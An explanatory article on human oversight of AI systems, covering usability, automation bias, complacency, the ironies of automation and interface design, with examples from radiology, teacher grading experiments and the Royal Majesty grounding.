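# Human-centred design, usability and user training in the human oversight of AI

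## What human oversight of AI requires of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks the output of a scan-reading tool, an air traffic controller who can overrule a computed flight path, and a technician who checks a hiring system's scores for signs of discrimination. Organisations rely on such people because technical safeguards leave some risks in place, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. The person assigned to monitor and intervene is called the overseer, and may also be the system's everyday user.

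Appointing someone to oversee an AI system does not by itself make the oversight effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The researchers also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

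### Usability and human-centred design

Whether the overseer has those means depends a good deal on how well the system fits the person. Human factors is the study of how people perform with machines and how to fit machines, tasks and training to people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the field's reference definitions. Its *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a specified context of use. Effectiveness means accuracy and completeness. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. The context of use covers the users, their goals and tasks,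 their resources and their surroundings, including the organisation they work in.

On this definition, usability is an outcome of use and not a property of the product, so the same software can be usable for one goal and poor for another. For example, a screen might show a radiologist an AI's finished report with a single button to accept it. The screen may do well on all three counts if the goal is to clear the night's scans, but badly if the goal is to notice which reports are wrong, and the radiologist may still like it. Testers who never specify catching errors as a goal will miss this difference.

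In the standard, ISO counts documentation, support and training as parts of an interactive system, where appropriate, so poor training of an overseer is a defect in the system as well as a staffing problem. ISO also prefers the term "use error" to "user error", to avoid implying that the user is to blame. A mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings can cause a use error, and the user may never learn of it.

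Human-centred design is an approach to building systems that aims to make them usable. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) sets out six principles for it. Designers start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involve users throughout, use evaluation with users to guide the design, work iteratively, consider the whole user experience, and include several disciplines in the team. The document does not cover health or safety in detail, so a developer who follows it can reasonably expect a usable product but still has to show separately that overseers catch dangerous outputs.

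### In the loop and on the loop

People often use the phrase "in the loop" for two different oversight jobs. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them by the person's causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can yield any output. A human on the loop oversees a system that produces output by default, and can prevent, change or override that output. The same distinction falls between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The scale treats this as one more step up, but a person who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

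A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even when it becomes routine. Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only for the on-the-loop role, and only when the person is prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene. By their definition, a clerk who must approve every decision and does so without judgement is in the loop but does not provide oversight. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws a similar distinction in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 seminar from which the framework of Gaube and colleagues grew. However, she lists both approving outputs and monitoring as kinds of human involvement that can each serve risk mitigation or accountability.

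Baum and Laux acknowledge that the strict usage is difficult to apply in practice. In many workplaces, the only person who could catch an error is the one whose decision is already part of the process. That person can hold both roles, but must then check a process while running it, which can lead to conflicts of interest and too much trust in the machine. They propose a second, independent overseer at a higher level, and design features that show when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

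Overseers on the loop also differ in when they can act. Some watch live, while others review afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and wrote feedback on its answers. Feedback at that stage can help later students, but not one who has already read a wrong explanation. Overseers can also set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person might adjust its sensitivity in advance.

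### The overseer's cycle

Gaube and colleagues describe the work of oversight as a loop of four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. One of their worked examples is an AI tool that looks for acute haemorrhage (bleeding) on CT scans of the head. Co-authors with knowledge of the field wrote the example to illustrate how the steps fit together, so it isn't evidence of how well radiologists perform them. Without being prompted, the tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage, moves suspicious scans up the worklist and drafts text for the report. The radiologist interprets the scan, then corrects and signs the report. The report therefore needs the radiologist's approval, whereas the tool's changes to the worklist take effect unless the radiologist overrides them.

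Suppose a patient moved during the scan, a condition in which such a tool performs worse, and the tool raises no flag. The radiologist *monitors* by reading the image and comparing the tool's output with the patient's history, earlier scans and the tool's known weaknesses. They *assess risk* by asking how likely the output is to be wrong and what would follow. A missed bleed delays referral to a neurosurgeon, while a bleed reported in error can lead to unnecessary treatment. The radiologist also has to judge how far to trust their own reading at the end of a busy shift, and a disagreement with the tool is itself a reason to look again. Fixed rules settle part of the *decision*, such as when a critical finding must go to another team at once, but the radiologist must still judge whether to accept the tool's output. To *intervene*, they may override the output, rewrite the report, reorder the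 queue, ask for a second opinion or alert the stroke team. They then go back to monitoring, taking into account what has changed.

People above the radiologist follow the same steps more slowly. Someone who sees one missed bleed cannot tell whether it was a chance error or a fault in the tool. Senior radiologists and safety staff, who review figures weekly or monthly, can spot a cluster of overrides or a change in the alert rate after a software update. They can restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it or raise the problem with the vendor. Compliance officers and regulators are a further layer and can demand retraining of the model or withdraw approval. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who does what at each level.

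Any of these steps can fail, for different reasons. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. They name three preconditions for monitoring, all about information, and two for intervention. The table sorts the main influences they mention by who can supply them.

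| Precondition | What must hold | Design | Training | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant cues reach the overseer in time | Logs, valid confidence estimates, alerts, access to the input | Little influence | Records in one place, not scattered over several systems |
| Information detection | The overseer notices the cues | Clear layout, alerts ranked by priority | Practice in where to look | Enough time for each case |
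| Information interpretation | The overseer judges correctly what the cues mean | Explanations of why a cue matters | Experience of faults, feedback on past outcomes | Clear standards for what counts as a problem |
| Oversight capability | The overseer is able to act | Displays that give a correct picture of the situation | Skill in the task and in the intervention | Authority, clear division of duties |
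| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action exists and is practicable at that moment | Controls that take little time and effort | Little influence | Policies, staffing, acceptance of delay and cost |

The two entries of "little influence" matter for anyone planning a course, because training cannot help a radiologist notice a confidence score that the software does not display, or stop a tool that the hospital gives nobody permission to stop. Training helps most with detection, interpretation and the skill to act. Even there, its effect depends on the factors in the other columns, since a radiologist with only a few seconds for each scan can make limited use of it.

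### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) identify four conditions a person must satisfy to be an effective overseer, meaning one who can reliably reduce a risk. All four must hold to a degree that suffices for the setting.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button on a factory robot gives the overseer this power, while a broken button or an override that everyone downstream ignores only appears to. For a tool that scores university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a score and report the problem to the provider.

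Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer may still be unsure about many other things.

Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues imagine a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. They consider such oversight ineffective, even though the person isn't being lazy.

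Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with suitable regard for everyone else affected. A racist overseeing university admissions fails this condition. A more ordinary example is a personnel manager who must keep a hiring tool fair but is also responsible for inviting only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

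The first three conditions are, on this account, also the conditions for moral responsibility. It follows that an overseer with no working override, or with no way of knowing that an output was wrong, is not morally responsible for the harm, whatever the job description says. (Sterz and colleagues caution against reading this as a legal definition.)

Causal power and epistemic access correspond closely to the preconditions for intervention and monitoring. Self-control and intentions are easier to overlook because better software may not improve them. Sterz and colleagues list five technical features that help an overseer, including intervention options, understandable systems and a preselection of outputs to review, but connect these only with causal power and epistemic access. Exhaustion, motivation and job design affect the other two conditions. Training is the only factor they say could,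 in principle, affect all four. Their overview identifies likely influences by reasoning and does not measure their effects. It may also understate how much interfaces can help. Faas and colleagues found that a filter for choosing which conversations to read made the tutors' work more stimulating, which should help attention, although a study of eight tutors is weak evidence for a general claim.

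### When review adds errors

An overseer who meets all these conditions reasonably well can still make matters worse, as simple arithmetic shows once a few terms are defined. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks the bleed on the blurred scan. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice, as when the tool marks a harmless calcification as blood and the radiologist reports a haemorrhage.

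Both let a wrong output through, so both lower the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate measures the opposite failing. It is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. (A tool that takes a calcification for blood has raised a false alarm of its own, but for the overseer this is simply a wrong output to catch.)

Suppose an AI errs in 20 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches 45% of the errors, which is 9, and misses the other 11. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 980 correct outputs, which is about 29. The total is now about 40 errors, twice as many as with no review, even though the reviewer left 97% of the correct outputs alone and would seem careful to most colleagues.

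The general condition is short. Let e be the AI's error share, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. After review, the share of cases that end in error is e × (1 − h) for the errors missed plus f × (1 − e) for the errors added. This is smaller than e only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

When 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if their hit rate is more than 49 times their false-alarm rate. In 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches 45% of errors removes 9 of the 20, so they must wrongly override fewer than 9 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 0.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, even a reviewer who caught every error would remove 20 and add about 29.

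The same person would be useful beside a worse system. If the AI erred in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer would catch 45 errors and add 27, leaving 82. At these two rates, the reviewer breaks even when the AI errs in 6.25% of cases. As an AI improves, a reviewer whose skill and attention stay the same will therefore eventually add more errors than they correct.

The condition assumes that the reviewer properly corrects every error they catch. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. In a written report, the reviewer may notice an error but replace it with another, so only errors that the reviewer both catches and properly corrects should count towards h.

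It also gives every error equal weight, which a hospital would not. In the invented case, review removes 9 errors and adds about 29, so review is still worth having if each error removed would have done more than about 3.3 times the harm of each error added. This may well be true for a tool that misses bleeds, if the added errors are mostly unnecessary second scans. But the radiologist can also wrongly dismiss a correct warning, and the added error is then a missed bleed.

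The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Urging overseers to be more suspicious will tend to increase both hits (rejecting wrong outputs) and false alarms (rejecting right ones), because overseers will need less evidence before stepping in. To raise the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate, overseers have to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, through better information or more skill. Anyone testing an interface or a training course for overseers therefore has to measure both rates, along with how often the AI errs in the work at hand.

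## Why people miss the errors of systems that usually work

Overseers find errors hardest to catch when they are rare. A system that often fails keeps people watching and gives them practice in stepping in, whereas one that nearly always works does neither. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in industrial plants and cockpits decades before hospitals asked radiologists to check the output of AI tools, and much of the best evidence on its causes still comes from that work.

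### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, where operators supervise continuous or batch production. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are a more or less arbitrary collection, and designers often give little thought to supporting the person who does them.

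The operator's remaining tasks are to watch the automation and to take over, or call someone who can, when it fails. Taking over requires skill that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have slipped back to the novice's level. This also makes faults harder to diagnose, because when a reading swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

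Knowledge fades in a similar way. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge expected people to remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 or 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has had no such preparation and must act quickly on very little information.

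Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to support the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

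Bainbridge thought another difficulty was more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. It is unclear how human judgement that was too weak to make a decision could be strong enough to check it.

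*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, illustrates the same difficulty with an imaginary system called DocBot, which diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while human doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the errors of the two are unrelated, DocBot and a doctor will disagree about 26 patients in every 100. DocBot will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about 8. A doctor who always trusts their own opinion corrects 8 of DocBot's 10 errors but adds 18 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To improve on DocBot, the doctor would have to work out which 8 of the 26 cases DocBot got wrong, and would need more than their original opinion to do so.

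Oversight can still help when doctors have information that the system lacks, for example that the patient moved during the scan or that the tool performs badly on a certain kind of image. This information can separate the 8 cases from the 18 even when the doctor is the weaker diagnostician overall. Bainbridge's "impossible" therefore fits an overseer who has the same information as the machine and less ability to use it, but it is too strong for one who has additional information.

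Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms learn to handle problems as part of normal work, but those who rarely have to step in must get almost all of that experience from training. A company that automates partly to save on skilled staff may therefore have to spend more on each person it keeps. The training is also harder to design. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so operators must learn general strategies for working out what is wrong as well as set responses. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

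Bainbridge drew on other people's studies rather than her own experiments. Parts of her argument also depend on the kind of work she had in mind. The loss of fine timing matters less for a person who checks an AI system's finished report, because they do not have to take control of a process while it is running. Her points about monitoring apply more directly, and researchers have since tested them.

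### Complacency as a shift of attention

Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers call this automation complacency, or monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Experiments suggest that it comes from how people divide their attention among several tasks, rather than from the laziness the term seems to imply.

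In the best-known experiments, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants did three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in a set of tanks, and monitored a panel of engine gauges. An automated system detected and corrected most engine malfunctions but sometimes missed one, which the participant then had to notice and deal with. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes for others.

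Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%. In a further experiment without the joystick and fuel tasks, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied. So people were able to read the gauges and recognise a failure. When they had three tasks, those with constant reliability had mostly stopped looking at the automated one. Varying reliability apparently gave the others a reason to keep checking it.

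These results seem at odds with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since people who only had to monitor did it very well. Frequent failures probably explain much of the difference. Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 study failed several times in a session, far more often than most overseers would experience. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to real conditions by including just one failure in a session. People were poor at detecting it, and in the more demanding versions of the task, fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

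Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. In their model, complacency results from an interaction between the person, the situation and the properties of the automation. Part of this process reinforces itself. After a long run without trouble, checking seems unnecessary, so the person checks less, notices fewer of the failures that do occur, and sees the system as more reliable than it is. Noticing a failure tends to counteract this. But if a missed failure has no visible consequence, or has one only months later in another department, nothing corrects the person's impression.

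Checking less can also be reasonable. Suppose that checking an output takes one minute and always catches any error, and that each missed error leads to 200 minutes of extra work. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a check saves two minutes of later work on average, so it is worth doing. If 0.1% are wrong, it saves only 12 seconds and isn't. People who check less often as a system improves may therefore be acting sensibly, and they are complacent only if they check less than the remaining risk justifies. In oversight, the risk often justifies more checking than overseers feel it does, because they spend the time on checks while other people bear the harm from missed errors.

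### The charge that complacency is a folk concept

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that it is one of several everyday notions that human-factors research had adopted as if they were scientific. An investigator who says that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency has renamed the miss without showing what happened in the pilot's mind. The explanation is also very hard to refute, because after an accident almost any missed signal can count as complacency. The psychologist Neville Moray also objected that even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures while looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove that the person monitored too little.

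Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended three related concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, separately from how well the person performs. Complacency can be defended in much the same way. If misses come from competition for attention, they should largely disappear when the competing tasks are removed. The 1993 results could have contradicted this prediction, but they supported it. Researchers can also identify poor monitoring before anything goes wrong by recording how often people check the relevant gauges.

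Moray's objection still limits what can be concluded from the 33%, because the experiment did not establish how often an ideal monitor would have looked at the gauges. The 82% in the other group shows that people with the same three tasks could catch many more failures, but not whether the extra looking was worth any loss of performance on the other tasks. "Complacency" therefore seems a sound name for a measurable pattern of attention, but its critics are mostly right to be suspicious when it is given as the cause of a particular accident or used to blame a particular overseer.

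Hollnagel and Dekker have since widened their criticism. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) applies Bainbridge's sense of "irony", a solution that makes the problem worse, to the field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. For example, a second alarm added because operators overlooked the first may become another reliable device that nobody monitors.

### When the advice itself misleads

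Complacency concerns how much people check a system, while automation bias concerns how they weigh its output. A radiologist who barely glances at scans that the AI has not flagged shows complacency. One who studies a scan carefully but still lets the AI's wrong marking decide the report shows automation bias. The two overlap most in omission errors, because a person who sees no alert may look less and may also take its absence as evidence that nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey regard them as different forms of closely related phenomena, with attention central to both. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

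The right remedy depends on why the overseer missed the error. An overseer who wasn't looking may need fewer competing tasks or more time, but one who looked and was persuaded that the output was correct will gain little from a second look at the same screen.

An earlier experiment shows how strongly AI suggestions can sway radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

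| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with good advice. With bad advice, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The most experienced group had only five members, so its exact figure is not very reliable. A tool that gave the wrong category in 30% of the test cases would be a poor one, and people may behave differently with a better tool or a real patient.

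*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply both when the AI missed a cancer and when it made an incorrect suggestion. In one trial it covers, wrong advice misled physicians who had received AI training. Sánchez nonetheless considers the evidence of harm weak, because it comes from single studies or studies with serious design limits, and it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

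Evidence from actual screening is more favourable to readers working with AI. Sánchez describes MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading in the Swedish screening programme with 105,934 women. Readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, as missed cases tend to, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The trial compared two ways of running an entire screening programme, so we cannot learn from it how often readers followed wrong advice. It does show that a tool can improve results overall even if its users sometimes defer to its mistakes, since automation bias does harm only when the tool is wrong, and a good tool is rarely wrong.

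### How strong the bias is among experts

The size of the effect depends a good deal on who takes part and what they are doing. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked at why experiments on AI advice contradict one another. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. Two other studies recruited people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but set them tasks unlike their own work, such as labelling medical articles by topic.

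Three studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no such evidence had also matched experts with suitable tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the automation bias reported in the literature may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly.

That explanation is plausible, but a count of studies is weak evidence for it because it ignores how many people each study tested and how wrong the advice was. (The groups of five, two and three also add up to ten studies, not nine.) Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present and tends to make people rely on the AI more. The count therefore can't separate the effect of who took part from the effect of the task. The survey also reports that people depend more on AI when a case has more variables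 or is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Experts face many such cases at work.

In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions drastically lowered radiologists' accuracy even though they were reading a familiar kind of image. This suggests that expertise and a familiar task do not remove the problem. The experiment's results by experience support a more modest version of the survey's claim, that skill reduces the bias without eliminating it.

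A much larger experiment on experts found a smaller effect. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and entered the mark they thought it deserved. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. The proposed mark was always either too harsh, for a student who had four parts right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one part right and deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed it to either a colleague or an AI system, and measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the deserved one.

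When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points away if they believed an AI had. That difference of 0.20 points (14%) rose to about 0.30 points after adjustment for subject, county and the teachers' backgrounds, which gives the paper's headline figure of 22%. Either difference is modest on a ten-point scale. The error common to both labels was larger. Even teachers who believed they were checking a colleague, and had the answers already marked for them, missed the fair mark by nearly half of the original three-point error. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be a tendency to stay close to any number already on the page.

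When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no statistically detectable difference. The average gap was 1.81 points under the AI label and 1.93 under the human one. This estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together, they found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. An organisation that tests its overseers only with outputs that are too generous could miss a tendency to let harsh ones stand. This would matter wherever AI scores people for something they need, such as a benefit or a university place.

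It is less clear why harshness matters. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a severe mark makes the AI seem competent, and in their statistical analysis perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. However, they asked teachers about these perceptions after the teachers had entered their marks, and they call the analysis only suggestive. The paper is also unclear on this point, because in one passage the AI label is associated with higher perceived competence in the harsh version, while in another teachers rate human graders as more able in both versions.

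The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, held a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among their counterparts, although some of these comparisons are too imprecise to establish a real difference. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference, unlike experience in the mammography study. A poor opinion of AI grading also gave little protection. The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet as a group they corrected less of the error in harsh marks when the marks were labelled as the AI's.

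Each teacher judged a single exercise, had no other tasks, and had not seen the system be right before. The kind of complacency seen in the flight simulation could not develop, so the experiment isolates the influence of the label. Goulas and colleagues point out that time pressure, fatigue and ambiguity in real grading might make teachers rely more on AI or judge more independently.

### Overriding correct outputs

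The Greek experiment used only wrong marks, so it could not show how often teachers would have changed correct ones. Such needless intervention is the opposite of missing an error, and human-factors researchers have long studied the two together. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

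Bainbridge noted a case in which help from a computer made performance worse. In that 1980 study, operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

The mammography results contain the same fault, although the paper's title draws attention to the other one. Radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, so they departed from roughly one correct suggestion in five, which is a high false-alarm rate. Of the 40 test images, 28 had correct suggestions and 12 had wrong ones, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. At the accuracies in the table, the very experienced readers would reach about 71% and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced readers accepted most of the bad advice and rejected enough of the good advice to do worse than the tool. Some of these departures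 may be differences of a single category, on which radiologists often disagree, so not every one would have affected a patient.

Recent research has found that people rely on AI too little in other settings. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. Even though they underweighted its predictions, they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

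Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good system. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, while those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the physicians' final diagnoses. The trial used written cases and a model that is now old. It doesn't show that the physicians rejected correct answers, since some may never have asked the model the right question.

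People can override a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The preprint *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* describes three experiments in which 5,798 participants each made 20 decisions, 115,960 in total, about financial support for locals and immigrants. Human review did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and may have made them worse. Participants' political preferences influenced which kinds of error they made. Closer attention would not correct errors that come from the overseer's preferences.

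Findings of too much and too little reliance on AI can both be true, even of the same person. For example, a teacher might always settle halfway between their own mark and the AI's. If a student deserves 8, the teacher's own mark is 8 and the AI proposes 5, the teacher gives 6.5 and has relied on the AI too much. If the teacher's own mark for the same student is 6 and the AI proposes 8, the teacher gives 7 and has relied on it too little. An experiment that contains only wrong advice can reveal only over-reliance, which is one reason studies of automation bias can make overseers look more gullible than they are.

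## How interfaces help or hinder checking and intervention

An attentive overseer who is not easily persuaded can still miss an error because of the interface. The information that would reveal the error may be missing from the screen, hard to notice or hard to interpret. An overseer who knows that something is wrong may also leave it uncorrected because correcting it is too much work. These faults correspond to four of Gaube and colleagues' five preconditions (availability, detection, interpretation and feasibility), and they need different remedies.

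Two accidents at sea show these faults in detail. In both, a crew supervising computerised controls misunderstood what the controls were doing, although neither accident involved AI.

### Missing information

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 34 hours later it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the causes in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

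The autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. Less than an hour after the ship left port, the antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind, current or sea, which slowly pushed the ship west of its track.

The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using the data would check the mark. The central console therefore switched from satellite positions to estimates without any visible change, so an officer could have studied it without learning that the ship was no longer using GPS.

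The officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a paper chart every hour, and the master came to the bridge several times to look at the chart and at the map on the radar screen. But the plotted positions came from the same GPS receiver as the map, so the two agreed. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land, and at the site of the grounding it showed the correct position. The officers treated it mainly as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the autopilot could not compare the two receivers' positions. The NTSB concluded that an automatic comparison, with an alarm for discrepancies, might have prevented the accident.

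An interface can help overseers check an output by putting an independent source of information next to it. A second display of the same data only looks like a check. When a radiologist reads head scans with an AI tool, for example, the tool's confidence score comes from the same model as its finding, so the two may well be wrong together. An earlier scan or the patient's history is more useful because the tool's errors don't affect it.

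Interfaces to large language models, the AI systems that generate text, often don't indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that these models tend to write fluently and confidently but cannot reliably express uncertainty, so users may assume that a well-written answer is accurate. Indicators of certainty affect how far people rely on AI. However, a trustworthy indicator is harder to compute for a language model than for older predictive systems, so designers may be unable to provide one even when they know it is needed.

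### Buried signals and alert fatigue

The Royal Majesty's receiver signalled its change of mode, but in a way that people were likely to miss. It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second, then displayed the letters SOL and DR, for an invalid satellite solution and dead reckoning, in very small characters on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

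The letters should have been visible for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what they meant and apparently read the coordinates from the same small screen every hour to plot the ship's position, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. Bainbridge had remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Something similar seems to have happened here, because the officers needed only the coordinates for plotting and not the letters beside them.

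The NTSB recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until someone silences them, and that officers be able to see the status of critical equipment from the console. This is good advice for rare, serious failures, but if designers apply it to every alert, important warnings become hard to notice again, this time because there are so many unimportant ones.

People respond less to alerts when they receive too many of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Some of the best evidence comes from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks for allergies, duplicate prescriptions and interactions with other drugs, and interrupts with a warning if it finds a problem. The doctor can usually override the warning. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto et al., 2024) pooled earlier studies and estimated that doctors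 overrode about 90% of interaction warnings.

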